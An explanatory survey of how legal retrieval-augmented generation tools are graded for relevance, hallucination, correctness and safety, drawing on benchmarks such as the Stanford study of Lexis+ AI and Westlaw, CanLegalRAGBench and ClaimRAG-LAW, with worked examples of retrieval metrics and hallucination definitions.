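# Evaluating retrieval-augmented generation for legal research: how relevance, hallucination, correctness and safety are graded

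## What a legal research system produces and why it is hard to grade

Legal research means finding the law that governs a question and showing where that law comes from. For decades lawyers did it by searching databases of statutes and court decisions and reading what they found. Since late 2023 the large legal publishers have also sold tools that write the answer. The user types a question in ordinary language and gets back a few paragraphs with linked sources. These tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system retrieves documents for a query and a language model then writes an answer from them. Publishers and researchers have people, or other language models, grade the answers on several qualities at once. The grading is difficult, and much of the difficulty comes from the law rather than the software.

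### Legal sources and their rank

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and a regulation is a rule issued by an executive agency. Case law consists of court decisions in earlier disputes. In common-law countries such as the United States and Canada, courts must follow many of those decisions under a principle called stare decisis. The part of a decision that binds later courts is the holding, which is what the court decided on a point of law. A written opinion also includes the facts, the arguments of both sides, and dicta, which are remarks on points the court did not need to decide. The legal scholars Abramowicz and Stearns argue that dicta are harder to identify than lawyers tend to assume.

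An authority is a legal source offered for a statement of law. It is binding if the court must follow it and persuasive if the court may choose to. This depends on jurisdiction, the area and subject matter over which a court or legislature has power, so different issues in the same case can have different binding authorities. Painter and Mayer (2017), in *Which Court Is Binding?*, a handout for law students at Georgetown, give the example of an arrest for pickpocketing in Virginia. Pickpocketing is a matter of state law, so on that issue the Virginia trial court must follow Virginia's appeals courts and its Supreme Court, while a ruling from a federal court or another state is only persuasive. The police also questioned the suspect without mentioning the right to a lawyer, which raises an issue under the federal Constitution. On that issue, the trial court must follow the U.S. Supreme Court.

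Authority can also lapse when a higher court overrules a decision or a legislature amends or repeals a statute. Lawyers therefore check their cases in a citator, a service that shows whether later cases have overruled or limited a decision and lists the later documents that cite it (Jenkins Law Library, *Case Verification*). *Understanding KeyCite and Shepard's Symbols on Westlaw and Lexis* (Dixon-Caldwell, 2025) describes two citators, KeyCite on the research service Westlaw and Shepard's on its rival Lexis. Both put warning symbols next to a case that has lost some or all of its force.

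The best-known example of lawyers skipping these checks is *Mata v. Avianca*, an airline passenger's lawsuit over an injured knee. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing six opinions that ChatGPT had invented, and most of the real cases in it did not support the points they were cited for. One of the lawyers had thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine. The lawyers stood by the invented opinions after the court ordered them to produce copies. In a sanctions order dated 22 June 2023, Judge Castel of a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge named on an invented opinion. The harms he listed included the other side's lost time and money and the client's possible loss of arguments based on real precedents.

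### One query through the pipeline

The chatbot in *Mata* wrote its cases without a legal database to draw on. RAG adds a search before the language model answers. *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of commercial research tools (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), compares this change to moving from a closed-book to an open-book setting. A question from *Position*, a paper on how to evaluate legal hallucination (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), illustrates the steps. Someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal.

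Before any query arrives, the publisher splits its collection into passages, or chunks, and builds an index of them. A keyword index records which passages contain which words. An embedding index stores a list of numbers for each passage, which a model computes so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. Where the publisher splits the text matters. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) gives the example of a sub-item in Article 150 of the Brazilian constitution that only names religious entities and temples. The words that forbid governments to tax them appear earlier in the article, so a chunk containing only the sub-item is authentic legal text but states no rule.

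The system then runs the query against the index. Keyword search often uses BM25, a formula that scores a passage higher the more often it contains the query's words, giving extra weight to rare words and correcting for length. Embedding search converts the query into numbers too and returns the nearest passages, so it can find a rule on the "time to file a notice of appeal" for a user who typed "deadline". Either method should find Rule 4 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which sets the time limits for appeals. But the nearest passage can be the wrong one. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a tool from the publisher LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case by a different judge, probably because the plaintiff was named William Luther and the short order contains the word "judge" nine times.

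Next, the system ranks the candidates and passes only the top few to the language model. One of the two systems tested at Bloomberg in *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) used BM25 to search and an open-source model to summarise the top five documents. The model writes its answer from the question and the retrieved passages, but it also draws on its training. Magesh and colleagues warn that this matters most where a special rule conflicts with a general one, because the training data probably contains far more text supporting the general rule. The system adds citations either while writing the answer or in a later pass.

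Newer systems search several times. The agent in *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) starts with a web search for general legal theory, then turns to a store of statutes when the web results are too imprecise to support reasoning about particular articles of law. The system can lose the right source at each extra search, and a grader who has only the final text cannot tell where that happened.

A system might answer the question about the Department of Veterans Affairs with "Yes. You have 30 days to appeal under Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A)." The rule is real and sets a 30-day limit, but the answer is wrong because Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

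### Why the answers resist grading

That error is easy to mark once someone has pointed to the second rule, but many legal questions have no single correct answer to grade against. Magesh and colleagues note that general question-answering tests mostly use questions whose answer is stated in some document. A legal question may be new or indeterminate, with no document that settles it, so two competent lawyers can write different answers that both deserve a good grade. Taranukhin and Shwartz would have raters label such points "unsettled" and give credit to an answer that reports the conflict. This is fairer than grading every answer against one key, but raters must then agree on whether the law is settled, which is itself a legal question.

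Even when the law is settled, the correct answer to a legal question depends on the place and the date. De Martim asks whether Brazilian constitutional law contained a right to housing in 1999. It did not, because housing was only added to the list of social rights by an amendment in 2000. Successive versions of the article share most of their words, so similarity search offers no principled basis for selecting the version in force in 1999. The law can also change without any change to the text. Brazil's constitutional clause on the presumption of innocence has not changed since 1988, yet binding decisions in 2009, 2016 and 2019 reversed the position on whether a defendant can go to prison after losing a first appeal but before final judgment. An answer key written in 2015 would have been wrong in 2017 and right again in 2020. Test builders do not always account for these differences. *CanLegalRAGBench*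 (2026), a set of test questions on Canadian case law, acknowledges that its evaluation largely ignored both the date of a decision and the rank of the court that made it.

An answer can look right but rely on law that does not apply. The 30-day answer would have been correct if the opponent in the appeal had been a private company, so a rater cannot grade it without the facts of the case. Overruled decisions cause a similar problem. In an answer on abortion law, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the U.S. Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a later case that describes *Casey*, rather than to *Casey* itself. No court has overturned *Reynolds*, and the citator showed a favourable symbol beside it, so a rater who checked only the linked case would have found nothing wrong.

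Omissions are even harder to catch, because there is no false sentence to find. Magesh and colleagues report an answer stating that a new Missouri statute made unauthorised camping on state land a misdemeanour, with a citation to *Byrd v. State*. The governor had signed that statute and the *Byrd* opinion discusses it, but the answer left out that the Missouri Supreme Court struck the statute down in that case. Someone checking the answer's words against the opinion would find them there, and would have to read the holding to see that the answer misleads.

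Length also makes answers hard to grade, because a long answer contains many claims, meaning the smallest statements that can be checked on their own. In the test by Magesh and colleagues, answers from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, another tool on the Westlaw platform. Suppose each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. An answer with 10 claims then has an 18% chance of containing at least one false claim (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and an answer with 30 claims has a 45% chance. If one false claim makes the whole answer count as wrong, a thorough tool will score worse than a terse one even when their individual claims are equally accurate.

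Graders can limit their work by checking only "consequential" claims, as Taranukhin and Shwartz propose. These are claims whose truth or falsity would plausibly change what the user does about, for example, a deadline, a right or a risk. They estimate that a first pass would still take 10 to 20 minutes per question in a narrow field of law, and that difficult items would need another 20 to 40 minutes of legal review.

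### Ordered grades and the four dimensions

Graders record their verdicts on different types of scale, and the type determines which calculations are valid. A nominal scale has unordered categories, such as statute, regulation and case. An ordinal scale, typically 1 to 4, has ordered grades but no fixed distance between them. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps represent equal amounts.

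Averaging grades is safe on an interval scale but doubtful on an ordinal one, which gives the order of the grades but not the distances between them. Suppose system X receives grades of 2 and 3 and system Y receives 1 and 4, so both average 2.5. Labelling the top grade 10 instead of 4 would keep the same order, but Y would then average 5.5 while X stayed at 2.5. The tie therefore depends on the spacing of the labels, which the raters did not judge.

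Graders accept this drawback because marking answers only right or wrong loses too much detail. Magesh and colleagues sorted answers into correct, incorrect and refusal, and counted an answer as correct if it was accurate but did not fully address the question. A four-point scale can place such an answer below a complete one and above a false one, and can separate an answer that misses a minor exception from one that invents a statute. Pradhan and colleagues used scales of 1 to 4 to grade both the passages their systems retrieved and the quality of the written answers. The extra detail depends on raters agreeing on the difference between a 2 and a 3.

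One overall grade would still mix up different faults, so evaluators grade each quality, or dimension, on its own scale. Four of them matter most for legal research:

- Relevance is whether a retrieved document, or an answer, bears on the legal question asked.
- Hallucination is a false statement, or a false assertion that a source supports a statement.
- Correctness is whether the answer states the law rightly for the question, place and date.
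- Safety is whether the answer avoids leading its user into a harmful legal step, including by declining or narrowing when authority is missing.

The 30-day answer would earn a high grade for relevance because it addresses the user's question and cites a rule on deadlines for civil appeals, but it deserves a low grade for correctness. It also does poorly on safety, since a user who reads it on day 40 may give up an appeal that is still open for another 20 days. Raters could well disagree about hallucination. The cited rule exists and contains a 30-day limit, so a rater who checks the citation against the rule's text will pass it, but a rater who checks whether the rule supports the advice to this particular user will not.

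## Relevance: grading what the system retrieves

A rater can grade relevance separately for the passages the system retrieves and the answer the model writes from them, and the two grades can differ. The 30-day answer in the Veterans Affairs example addressed the user's question but relied on a passage that did not govern the case. A system can also find the right case, only for the model to write about a side issue in it. Pradhan and colleagues graded the two separately at Bloomberg Law on their scales of 1 to 4.

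### Grading a passage from 1 to 4

Pradhan and colleagues did not publish definitions of their four grades. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a search-evaluation programme of the US standards agency NIST, has a public four-grade scale that runs from 0 to 3. *Judging the Judges* (2025) gives its wording. The table below adds one to each TREC grade and applies the scale to the Veterans Affairs question.

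| Grade | Meaning | Example passage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Deals with the query and contains the exact answer | Rule 4(a)(1)(B), which allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party |
| 3 | Contains some of the answer, but unclearly or among other material | A long opinion that mentions the 60-day limit in passing |
| 2 | Seems related but does not answer the query | An explanation of where to file a notice of appeal |
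| 1 | Has nothing to do with the query | A rule on selecting jurors |

Rule 4(a)(1)(A), on which the 30-day answer relied, is the difficult passage to grade. It gives a number of days for civil appeals, so a rater who sees only the query and the passage might give it a 4, while a lawyer who knows the next subparagraph would give it a 2. The definitions are clear enough, but applying them takes legal knowledge that the passage does not supply.

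According to *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), NIST's assessors gave the lowest grade to 64% of the passages in past TREC judging pools and the highest to only 6%. Most of the passages, including many with the lowest grade, shared words with the query.

Some legal datasets replace the general wording with legal criteria. For an early Chinese dataset of criminal cases, experts compared the key facts of two cases and chose one of four levels of relevance. Li, Shao and colleagues (2023) considered this too narrow, because cases with similar facts can differ in other ways that matter to a court. For *LeCaRDv2*, their experts also compared the penalty and the procedure.

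### Why similar text can be legally irrelevant

Suppose a tenant asks how long a landlord has to return a deposit. The index holds the tenant's state statute, which allows 30 days, and a neighbouring state's statute, which allows 45. Because their wording is almost the same, they will get nearly equal similarity scores. The neighbouring state's statute may rank first if it says "deposit" where the home statute says "security". Only the home statute governs the tenancy, so a grader should give it a 4 and the other at most a 2.

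The language model does not always correct the error when the retriever returns a case from the wrong jurisdiction. In one answer from the *CanLegalRAGBench* tests, the model attributed a British Columbia Supreme Court case to the Yukon courts, which matched the query, even though the retrieved document stated both the court and the province.

Lawyers have less trouble with the distinction. *High Recall, Small Data* (2024), a paper on evaluating a live legal search engine, cites earlier research in which legal professionals agreed strongly on factors such as a source's authority and its place in the legal hierarchy. A system can store both as document metadata, but it cannot reliably infer them from how closely the text resembles a query.

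The provision that decides a question may also share little vocabulary with it. In a South Korean fire-safety example from *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), someone asked the National Fire Agency whether an open-air corridor counts towards the floor area used to classify a storey as "windowless". The best textual match is the article that defines a windowless storey. That article refers to a building decree for how to measure floor area, and the decree settles the question. De Martim describes the underlying mismatch between similarity, which is reciprocal, and dependence between provisions, which can run in only one direction.

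Chae and colleagues tested retrieval on 876 real questions. BM25 found 23% of the relevant provisions in its top ten results, and the better of two embedding models found 54%. Following the citations between provisions raised the weaker embedding model from 49% to 53% but the better one by only about one point, and both still missed many relevant provisions.

A retrieved passage can be irrelevant even if it comes from the right judgment. For *LegalPincite*, Rampisela, Olsen and Colavizza (2026) built a dataset from judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union, and two legal experts checked some of the paragraphs. The experts accepted a paragraph if it contained the rule at issue, word for word or in a different or expanded version. They rejected paragraphs that reported a party's argument, described domestic law or recounted the facts.

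One *CanLegalRAGBench* query shows that a passage can share a query's vocabulary but describe a different situation. The user wanted to know what happens to an ex-partner who keeps entering the user's home, even after the police have been involved. Two systems returned a passage that also involves a home, an unwelcome entry and the police, but it is about police officers entering a murder suspect's trailer without permission.

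### Scoring a ranked list

A system returns a list of passages, so evaluators need to combine the passages' grades into one score. The simplest measure is recall at k, the share of all relevant documents that appear among the first k results. It ignores the order of those results, which matters in RAG because the system usually passes only the top few passages to the language model.

Discounted cumulative gain (DCG), which Järvelin and Kekäläinen described in 2002, gives more credit for relevant passages near the top. In a common form, the score for the first k results is:

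DCG@k = g₁/log₂(2) + g₂/log₂(3) + … + gₖ/log₂(k + 1)

Here gᵢ is the gain of the passage at rank i, a number derived from its grade. The divisor is 1 at the first rank, about 1.58 at the second and 2 at the third, so the same passage earns less further down. Raw totals depend on how many relevant passages a query has. Evaluators therefore divide by the ideal DCG (IDCG), which is the score of the best possible ordering:

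nDCG@k = DCG@k / IDCG@k

The two deposit statutes have grades of 4 and 2. Subtracting 1 from each grade, so that an irrelevant passage has a gain of 0, gives them gains of 3 and 1.

- With the home statute first, DCG is 3/1 + 1/1.58 = 3.63. This is the ideal order, so nDCG is 1.
- With the neighbour's statute first, DCG is 1/1 + 3/1.58 = 2.89, so nDCG is 2.89/3.63 = 0.80.

Recall is the same in both cases. The loss of 0.20 comes from the order alone, but its size depends on how the evaluator converts grades into gains. Another common version sets the gain to 2 to the power of the grade, minus 1, which turns grades of 3 and 1 into gains of 7 and 1, so the reversed list scores 0.71. Averaging ordinal grades has the same problem.

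Normalising also hides the absence of a good source. If the best passage in the collection is graded only 2, a system that ranks it first gets a perfect nDCG of 1, even though nothing it retrieved answers the question.

Both measures assume that the evaluator knows which documents are relevant. *CanLegalRAGBench* tests this assumption with 532 queries that a language model generated from real Canadian decisions. Law students and a paralegal searched for cases that would help answer each query and marked an average of six sources as relevant. The best of 46 retrieval set-ups found 46% of these sources in its top ten results and had an nDCG of 0.52.

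For 30 of the queries, experts then graded what four of the best systems had retrieved. They found relevant documents that the original annotators had not listed, and counting these raised nDCG substantially. Recall fell for most of the systems, which can happen because each added document also increases the number a system should have found. For example, a system that retrieved three of six relevant cases has a recall of 50%. If experts identify four more relevant cases, and the system had retrieved one of them, it now has four of ten and its recall falls to 40%.

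The order of the systems hardly changed, with one pair swapping places on each measure. Incomplete labels may therefore matter little for ranking systems, but they make the absolute scores unreliable. Correcting the labels took the experts more than an hour per query on average.

*BriefMe* (2025), a set of tasks on writing legal briefs, illustrates the same uncertainty. Its legal expert reviewed 40 searches in which no model had found the case that the brief cited. In 17 of them, all five top results from one of the two best retrievers were on the right topic. A score based on the one cited case counts all these results as misses, although some might have supported the brief equally well and others might have shared only its subject.

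### Swapping the retriever and the language model

A wrong answer can come from poor retrieval or from a model that misused good passages. Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, tried to separate these causes by varying both the retriever and the model. Their collection has 4,876 passages from the Criminal Charge Book, a reference work on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They drew passages at random and wrote 100 questions, each meant to need one particular passage. They worded the questions as differently from the passages as they could, so that matching vocabulary would not be enough to find the right one.

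Butler and Butler wrote their own questions because they distrust datasets that infer relevance from citations. Courts around the world cite *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, on points of law unrelated to snails or drinks. A rater therefore cannot tell from a citation alone what the case is relevant to.

They paired each of three embedding models with each of two language models, making six systems, and ran every question through all six. GPT-5.2 graded each result yes or no on three measures. An answer was correct if it entailed the reference answer, and grounded if the retrieved passages supported it, whether or not those passages were relevant. Retrieval succeeded if the system found the labelled passage. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the second is for GPT-5.2.

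| Embedding model | Labelled passage found | Correct answers | Grounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder (Isaacus) | 86% | 95% / 93% | 95% / 97% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large (OpenAI) | 52% | 77% / 76% | 96% / 87% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 (Google) | 53% | 75% / 73% | 92% / 82% |

Compared with OpenAI's embedder, Kanon 2 raised retrieval accuracy by 34 points. Averaged over the two language models, correctness rose by 17.5 points and groundedness by 4.5. The choice of language model changed average correctness by less than 2 points, which was not statistically significant. It mattered more for groundedness. Replacing Gemini with GPT-5.2 lowered groundedness by 9 or 10 points with either of the weaker embedders, but made no detectable difference with Kanon 2. Butler and Butler infer that poor passages make some models more likely to invent facts.

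Butler and Butler founded Isaacus, which makes the commercial Kanon 2 Embedder and sponsored the benchmark. They disclose these ties and have released their data and code, so others can repeat the test, but the result still needs independent support.

*CanLegalRAGBench* did not find a similar lead for Kanon 2 when it compared the model with Google's Gemini Embedding 001 on Canadian cases, using the same chunk size and no further processing. Kanon 2 had the lower nDCG, 0.39 against 0.44, and recall was almost equal. The Victorian collection is a single reference book, while the Canadian one consists mostly of court decisions. The large lead Butler and Butler found may therefore be specific to the Victorian material or to the way they wrote their questions.

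### Assigning each error to a cause

Butler and Butler first check whether the retrieved passages support the answer. If they don't, the answer counts as a hallucination, even if it is correct. If the passages support the answer but it is wrong, they class it as a retrieval error when the labelled passage was not retrieved, and a reasoning error when it was.

The order of the checks affects how many errors are attributed to retrieval and how many to generation. Suppose the right passage is missing and the model invents a rule to fill the gap. Butler and Butler record a hallucination, although they would agree that poor retrieval may have caused it. *RAGExplorer* (2026), a general tool for diagnosing RAG systems, checks retrieval before generation and would usually attribute the same failure to retrieval. It also sets correct answers aside at the start, so a correct but unsupported answer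 never counts as an error. The shares of retrieval and generation errors in two studies are comparable only if both ran the checks in the same order.

### Does retrieval set the ceiling?

Butler and Butler conclude that retrieval sets the ceiling for many legal RAG systems, but their figures show that a system can answer correctly without retrieving the labelled passage. With OpenAI's embedder, the system found that passage for 52 of the 100 questions, yet Gemini answered 77 correctly, so at least 25 correct answers came without it. Only four of Gemini's answers in that set-up lacked support, so at least 21 of the 25 had support from other passages. This fits Butler and Butler's explanation that several passages can answer the same question. It also means that their retrieval score understates how often the system found something useful.

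A weaker version of the claim, that better retrieval leads to much better answers, has more support. *CanLegalRAGBench* includes an "oracle" condition, in which the system can draw only on the documents that the human annotators chose. This removes the risk of retrieving the wrong case, although the system may still select the wrong chunk of the right one. Accuracy rose for all three language models:

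| Language model | Accuracy with normal retrieval | Accuracy with the right documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 43% | 58% |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 49% | 63% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 42% | 58% |

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside law. In a pilot with 50 questions, three models answered more accurately when they received all the necessary articles plus 20 distracting ones than when they relied on a search that returned up to 100 results.

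In the Canadian test, giving the model the right documents raised accuracy by 14 to 16 points but still left it about 40 points short of a perfect score. Accuracy here is the share of claims in the generated answer that also follow from the reference answer, so a true statement that the human annotator left out counts against the model. The remaining gap therefore doesn't measure legal errors alone, and it doesn't necessarily mean that generation is a larger problem than retrieval.

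The researchers examined 25 claims that Qwen made in the oracle condition and that the reference answer did not support. Twenty were too detailed or irrelevant to the question, and only two were hallucinations. Qwen's answers averaged 14,685 characters, against about 3,900 for the reference answers. The sample is small and covers one model, but it suggests that even with good passages, much of the shortfall was a lack of answer relevance rather than false law.

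The choice of components to test also affects which one seems to matter most. Butler and Butler tested two leading language models of similar strength, but embedders that differed by up to 34 points in retrieval accuracy, so retrieval was likely to matter more. *LRAGE* (2025) used language models that differed more in strength. On criminal-law questions from the Korean bar exam, adding documents from a BM25 search raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.5% to 50%, but lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, from 27.5% to 12.5%. Both models are now old, but the result shows that a weak model can do worse with retrieved text than without it.

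Kim and Lee (2025), in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, seem to offer the strongest evidence against the ceiling. At KAIST, a South Korean university, they tested 12 combinations of retriever, reranker (a second model that reorders the retrieved documents) and language model on 1,039 citizens' questions to the finance ministry. Queries with a higher nDCG in the top 20 documents tended to get better answers. With GPT-4o, these queries got fewer incorrect answers in all six combinations.

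Kim and Lee also report that higher recall, meaning more of the relevant provisions in the top 200, was associated with worse answers, which they attribute to information overload. That explanation does not fit their design, because the language model received 20 documents every time, however many relevant ones were in the top 200. The statistical evidence is also weak. Of 36 estimates of the effect of recall, four were significant at the 5% level. All four linked higher recall to worse answers, but chance alone would produce about two significant results.

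They then asked GPT-4o to name the cause of each incorrect answer. For the incorrect answers GPT-4o itself had written, it attributed about 72% to misinterpretation of the law and about 27% to retrieval. The prompt included the question, the generated answer and the expert's answer, but not the documents the system had retrieved, so GPT-4o could identify that an answer relied on the wrong law but not whether the right law had been retrieved. The 27% is probably too low, because for more than half of all queries the retrievers had found none of the provisions that the experts cited.

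## Hallucination: false statements and false support

Butler and Butler count even a correct answer as a hallucination if the retrieved passages do not support it. A publisher that promises hallucination-free citations would not count that answer as a hallucination as long as every source it cites exists. Hallucination rates are therefore comparable only if the evaluators defined hallucination the same way.

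### Four definitions

The narrowest definition of hallucination covers only invented sources. Magesh and colleagues found that vendors used the term inconsistently. One executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations. Another had defined hallucinations in a press release as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false". LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", a promise that covers the links but not the statements around them.

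A citation can be only partly real, because a judgment that exists may not contain the paragraph or quotation cited from it. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore want every test to state how strictly it checks that a source exists.

Computer scientists usually check for hallucinations by comparing the answer with the retrieved text. Yu and Zhang (2026), in *RT4CHART*, split an answer into claims and label each one entailed if the retrieved text supports it, contradicted if the text conflicts with it, and baseless if the text does neither. They count contradicted and baseless claims as hallucinations, whether or not the claims are true. Such labels are easy to get wrong. When Yu and Zhang re-annotated existing test data, they found 1.68 times more hallucinations than the original labels recorded.

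*RAGChecker* (2024), a general framework for diagnosing RAG systems, adds a second condition. A claim is a hallucination only if it is missing from both the reference answer and every retrieved passage. If a retrieved passage supports a claim that the reference answer lacks, the error is classed as "noise sensitivity", meaning that the model picked up wrong or irrelevant material. If the claim matches the reference answer but no passage supports it, it is classed as "self-knowledge".

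Magesh and colleagues use a definition suited to lawyers, in which an answer is hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded. One false statement, or one citation to a source that does not support the point, is enough. The source must also apply to the question, so an answer that accurately repeats a retrieved case from the wrong jurisdiction is misgrounded, even though it is grounded in the computer-science sense.

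The table applies the four definitions to four answers. It assumes that no retrieved passage supports either of the statements about marriage.

| Answer | Invented source | Unsupported by retrieved text | *RAGChecker* | Incorrect or misgrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a false rule and cites an invented case | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| States correctly that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case on police questioning | No | Yes | No | Yes |
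| Tells a tenant to expect a deposit back within 45 days, citing a retrieved statute from the neighbouring state | No | No | No | Yes |
| States correctly that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage, but cites nothing | No | Yes | No | No |

Only the first answer is a hallucination under every definition. The third would mislead the tenant, but it is a hallucination only under the definition by Magesh and colleagues.

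A vendor can thus keep a promise of hallucination-free citations even when the answer is wrong. In the abortion answer from Lexis+ AI, the link to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds* met the vendor's standard, but the answer misstated the law, which made it a hallucination by the lawyers' definition. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could link every query to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 school segregation case, and still meet the vendor's standard. They also cite a 2024 report by McGreel that Lexis+ AI had cited cases dated 2025, which suggests that the tool sometimes failed to meet even that standard.

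The computer-science definitions suit a developer who wants to know whether the model's answers stick to the retrieved passages. A lawyer needs the broader definition, but it puts an invented statute and an ordinary misreading in the same category.

### The Stanford test of 2024

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, published their final results in 2025 but ran the queries between March and May 2024, so the rates describe products that are now more than two years old. Of the 202 queries, 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or date, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The team registered the queries publicly before testing so it could not pick questions on which the tools had done badly.

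Raters with legal training graded every answer by hand. They first decided whether it was correct, and looked at its sources only if it was. The team illustrated the labels with possible answers to the question of whether the Constitution protects same-sex marriage:

| Label | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and grounded | Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which recognised the right | Accurate |
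| Correct but misgrounded | Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona* | Hallucinated |
| Correct but ungrounded | Yes, with no citation | Incomplete |
| Incorrect | No | Hallucinated |
| Refusal | The tool declines to answer | Incomplete |

An answer without citations counted as incomplete because it lacks something the user needs but contains no false statement. A fourth rater regraded 48 responses and gave the same outcome for 85% of them.

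The team tested three commercial tools and, for comparison, GPT-4 without any retrieval. The last column of the results leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
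| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

A tool can have a low hallucination rate because it seldom answers. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often, but Lexis+ AI gave more than three times as many accurate answers. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by the publisher's own editors, did not completely answer most of the queries. When it did, it was about as unreliable as GPT-4.

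The comparison with GPT-4 probably overstates the benefit of retrieval. The team instructed GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary and to cite case law, while the commercial tools received only the query. These instructions made the answers easier to compare, but they may have led GPT-4 to answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

One of Westlaw's errors concerned the deadline for asking a bankruptcy court to rule that a debt survives bankruptcy. The answer described a paragraph in Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that makes this deadline jurisdictional, meaning that the court has no power to hear a late request. The rule contains no such paragraph. The statement seems to come from a 1996 bankruptcy decision that the tool had retrieved, and a 2004 Supreme Court decision makes it unlikely to be good law.

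Lexis+ AI made a different kind of error in an answer about searching a car after the driver fails to produce identification. It described *Arturo D.*, a California decision that had allowed such searches, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.* Both cases exist, and *Lopez* discusses the right subject, so a lawyer would have to read it to discover that it holds the opposite.

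Westlaw's answers sometimes included statements from overruled cases without citing anything for them. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system added citations after writing the text and left out cases that KeyCite had marked with a red flag. Such a filter would keep flagged cases out of the citations but leave their rules in the answer, with no link for the user to check.

The team also looked for the causes of each hallucination. Of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, 61% involved a reasoning error and 20% involved poor retrieval. For Lexis+ AI, the figures were 28% and 47%. Citing an authority that did not apply to the question contributed to 23% to 38% of hallucinations, depending on the tool. An answer could have several causes, and the raters could see which documents a tool had retrieved but not which passages the model had received. Even so, the difference between the two products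 is a reason to doubt that either retrieval or generation is the main cause of error across legal RAG systems.

Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions to test the claim that RAG had solved hallucination. They do not present their hallucination rates as estimates for everyday use. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool after the test, so the results do not cover it. With that release, the company restated its promise, saying it did not offer perfection but all linked citations were hallucination-free.

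### Counting claims and counting answers

The Stanford rates count whole answers, but evaluators can also count the false claims in them. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) introduces ClaimRAG-LAW for this purpose. The dataset has reference answers for 317 questions, 149 in English on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and 168 in French on Luxembourg's Civil Code. GPT-4 generated the questions and answers from the legal texts, and one legal expert checked them.

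In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), the same three researchers analysed the answers of eight systems. Each system combined either BM25 or the embedding model E5 with one of four language models, none of which is current. The claim-level rate is the share of claims that are hallucinated, and the answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one such claim.

| System | GDPR: claims per answer | GDPR: claims hallucinated | GDPR: answers affected | Civil Code: claims hallucinated | Civil Code: answers affected |
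|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| BM25 + Mixtral 8x7B | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 4.1% | 15.5% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 11.2% | 32.1% |
| E5 + Mixtral 8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
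| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 4.9% | 22.0% |

The claim-level and answer-level rates can rank systems differently. On the GDPR questions, BM25 with GPT-4 had the second-lowest claim-level rate but the third-highest answer-level rate. E5 with Mixtral had a higher proportion of false claims, but it made fewer than half as many claims per answer, so fewer of its answers contained one.

BM25 with GPT-5 hallucinated 1.5% of its GDPR claims and made about 18 claims per answer. If these errors were independent, about 24% of its answers would contain at least one (1 − 0.985¹⁸). The observed share was 20.1%, or 30 of the 149 answers.

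The real gap is probably wider. The published 1.5% seems to be the average of the rates for each answer, which gives short answers the same weight as long ones. Das and colleagues also report how many answers had one, two or more hallucinated claims, and those counts add up to 51 false claims out of roughly 2,670, or 1.9%. If errors were independent, that rate would produce at least one in 29% of answers. The answers varied widely in length, which explains part of the difference. Errors also clustered, with two or more false claims in 15 of the 149 answers, compared with about seven if errors were independent.

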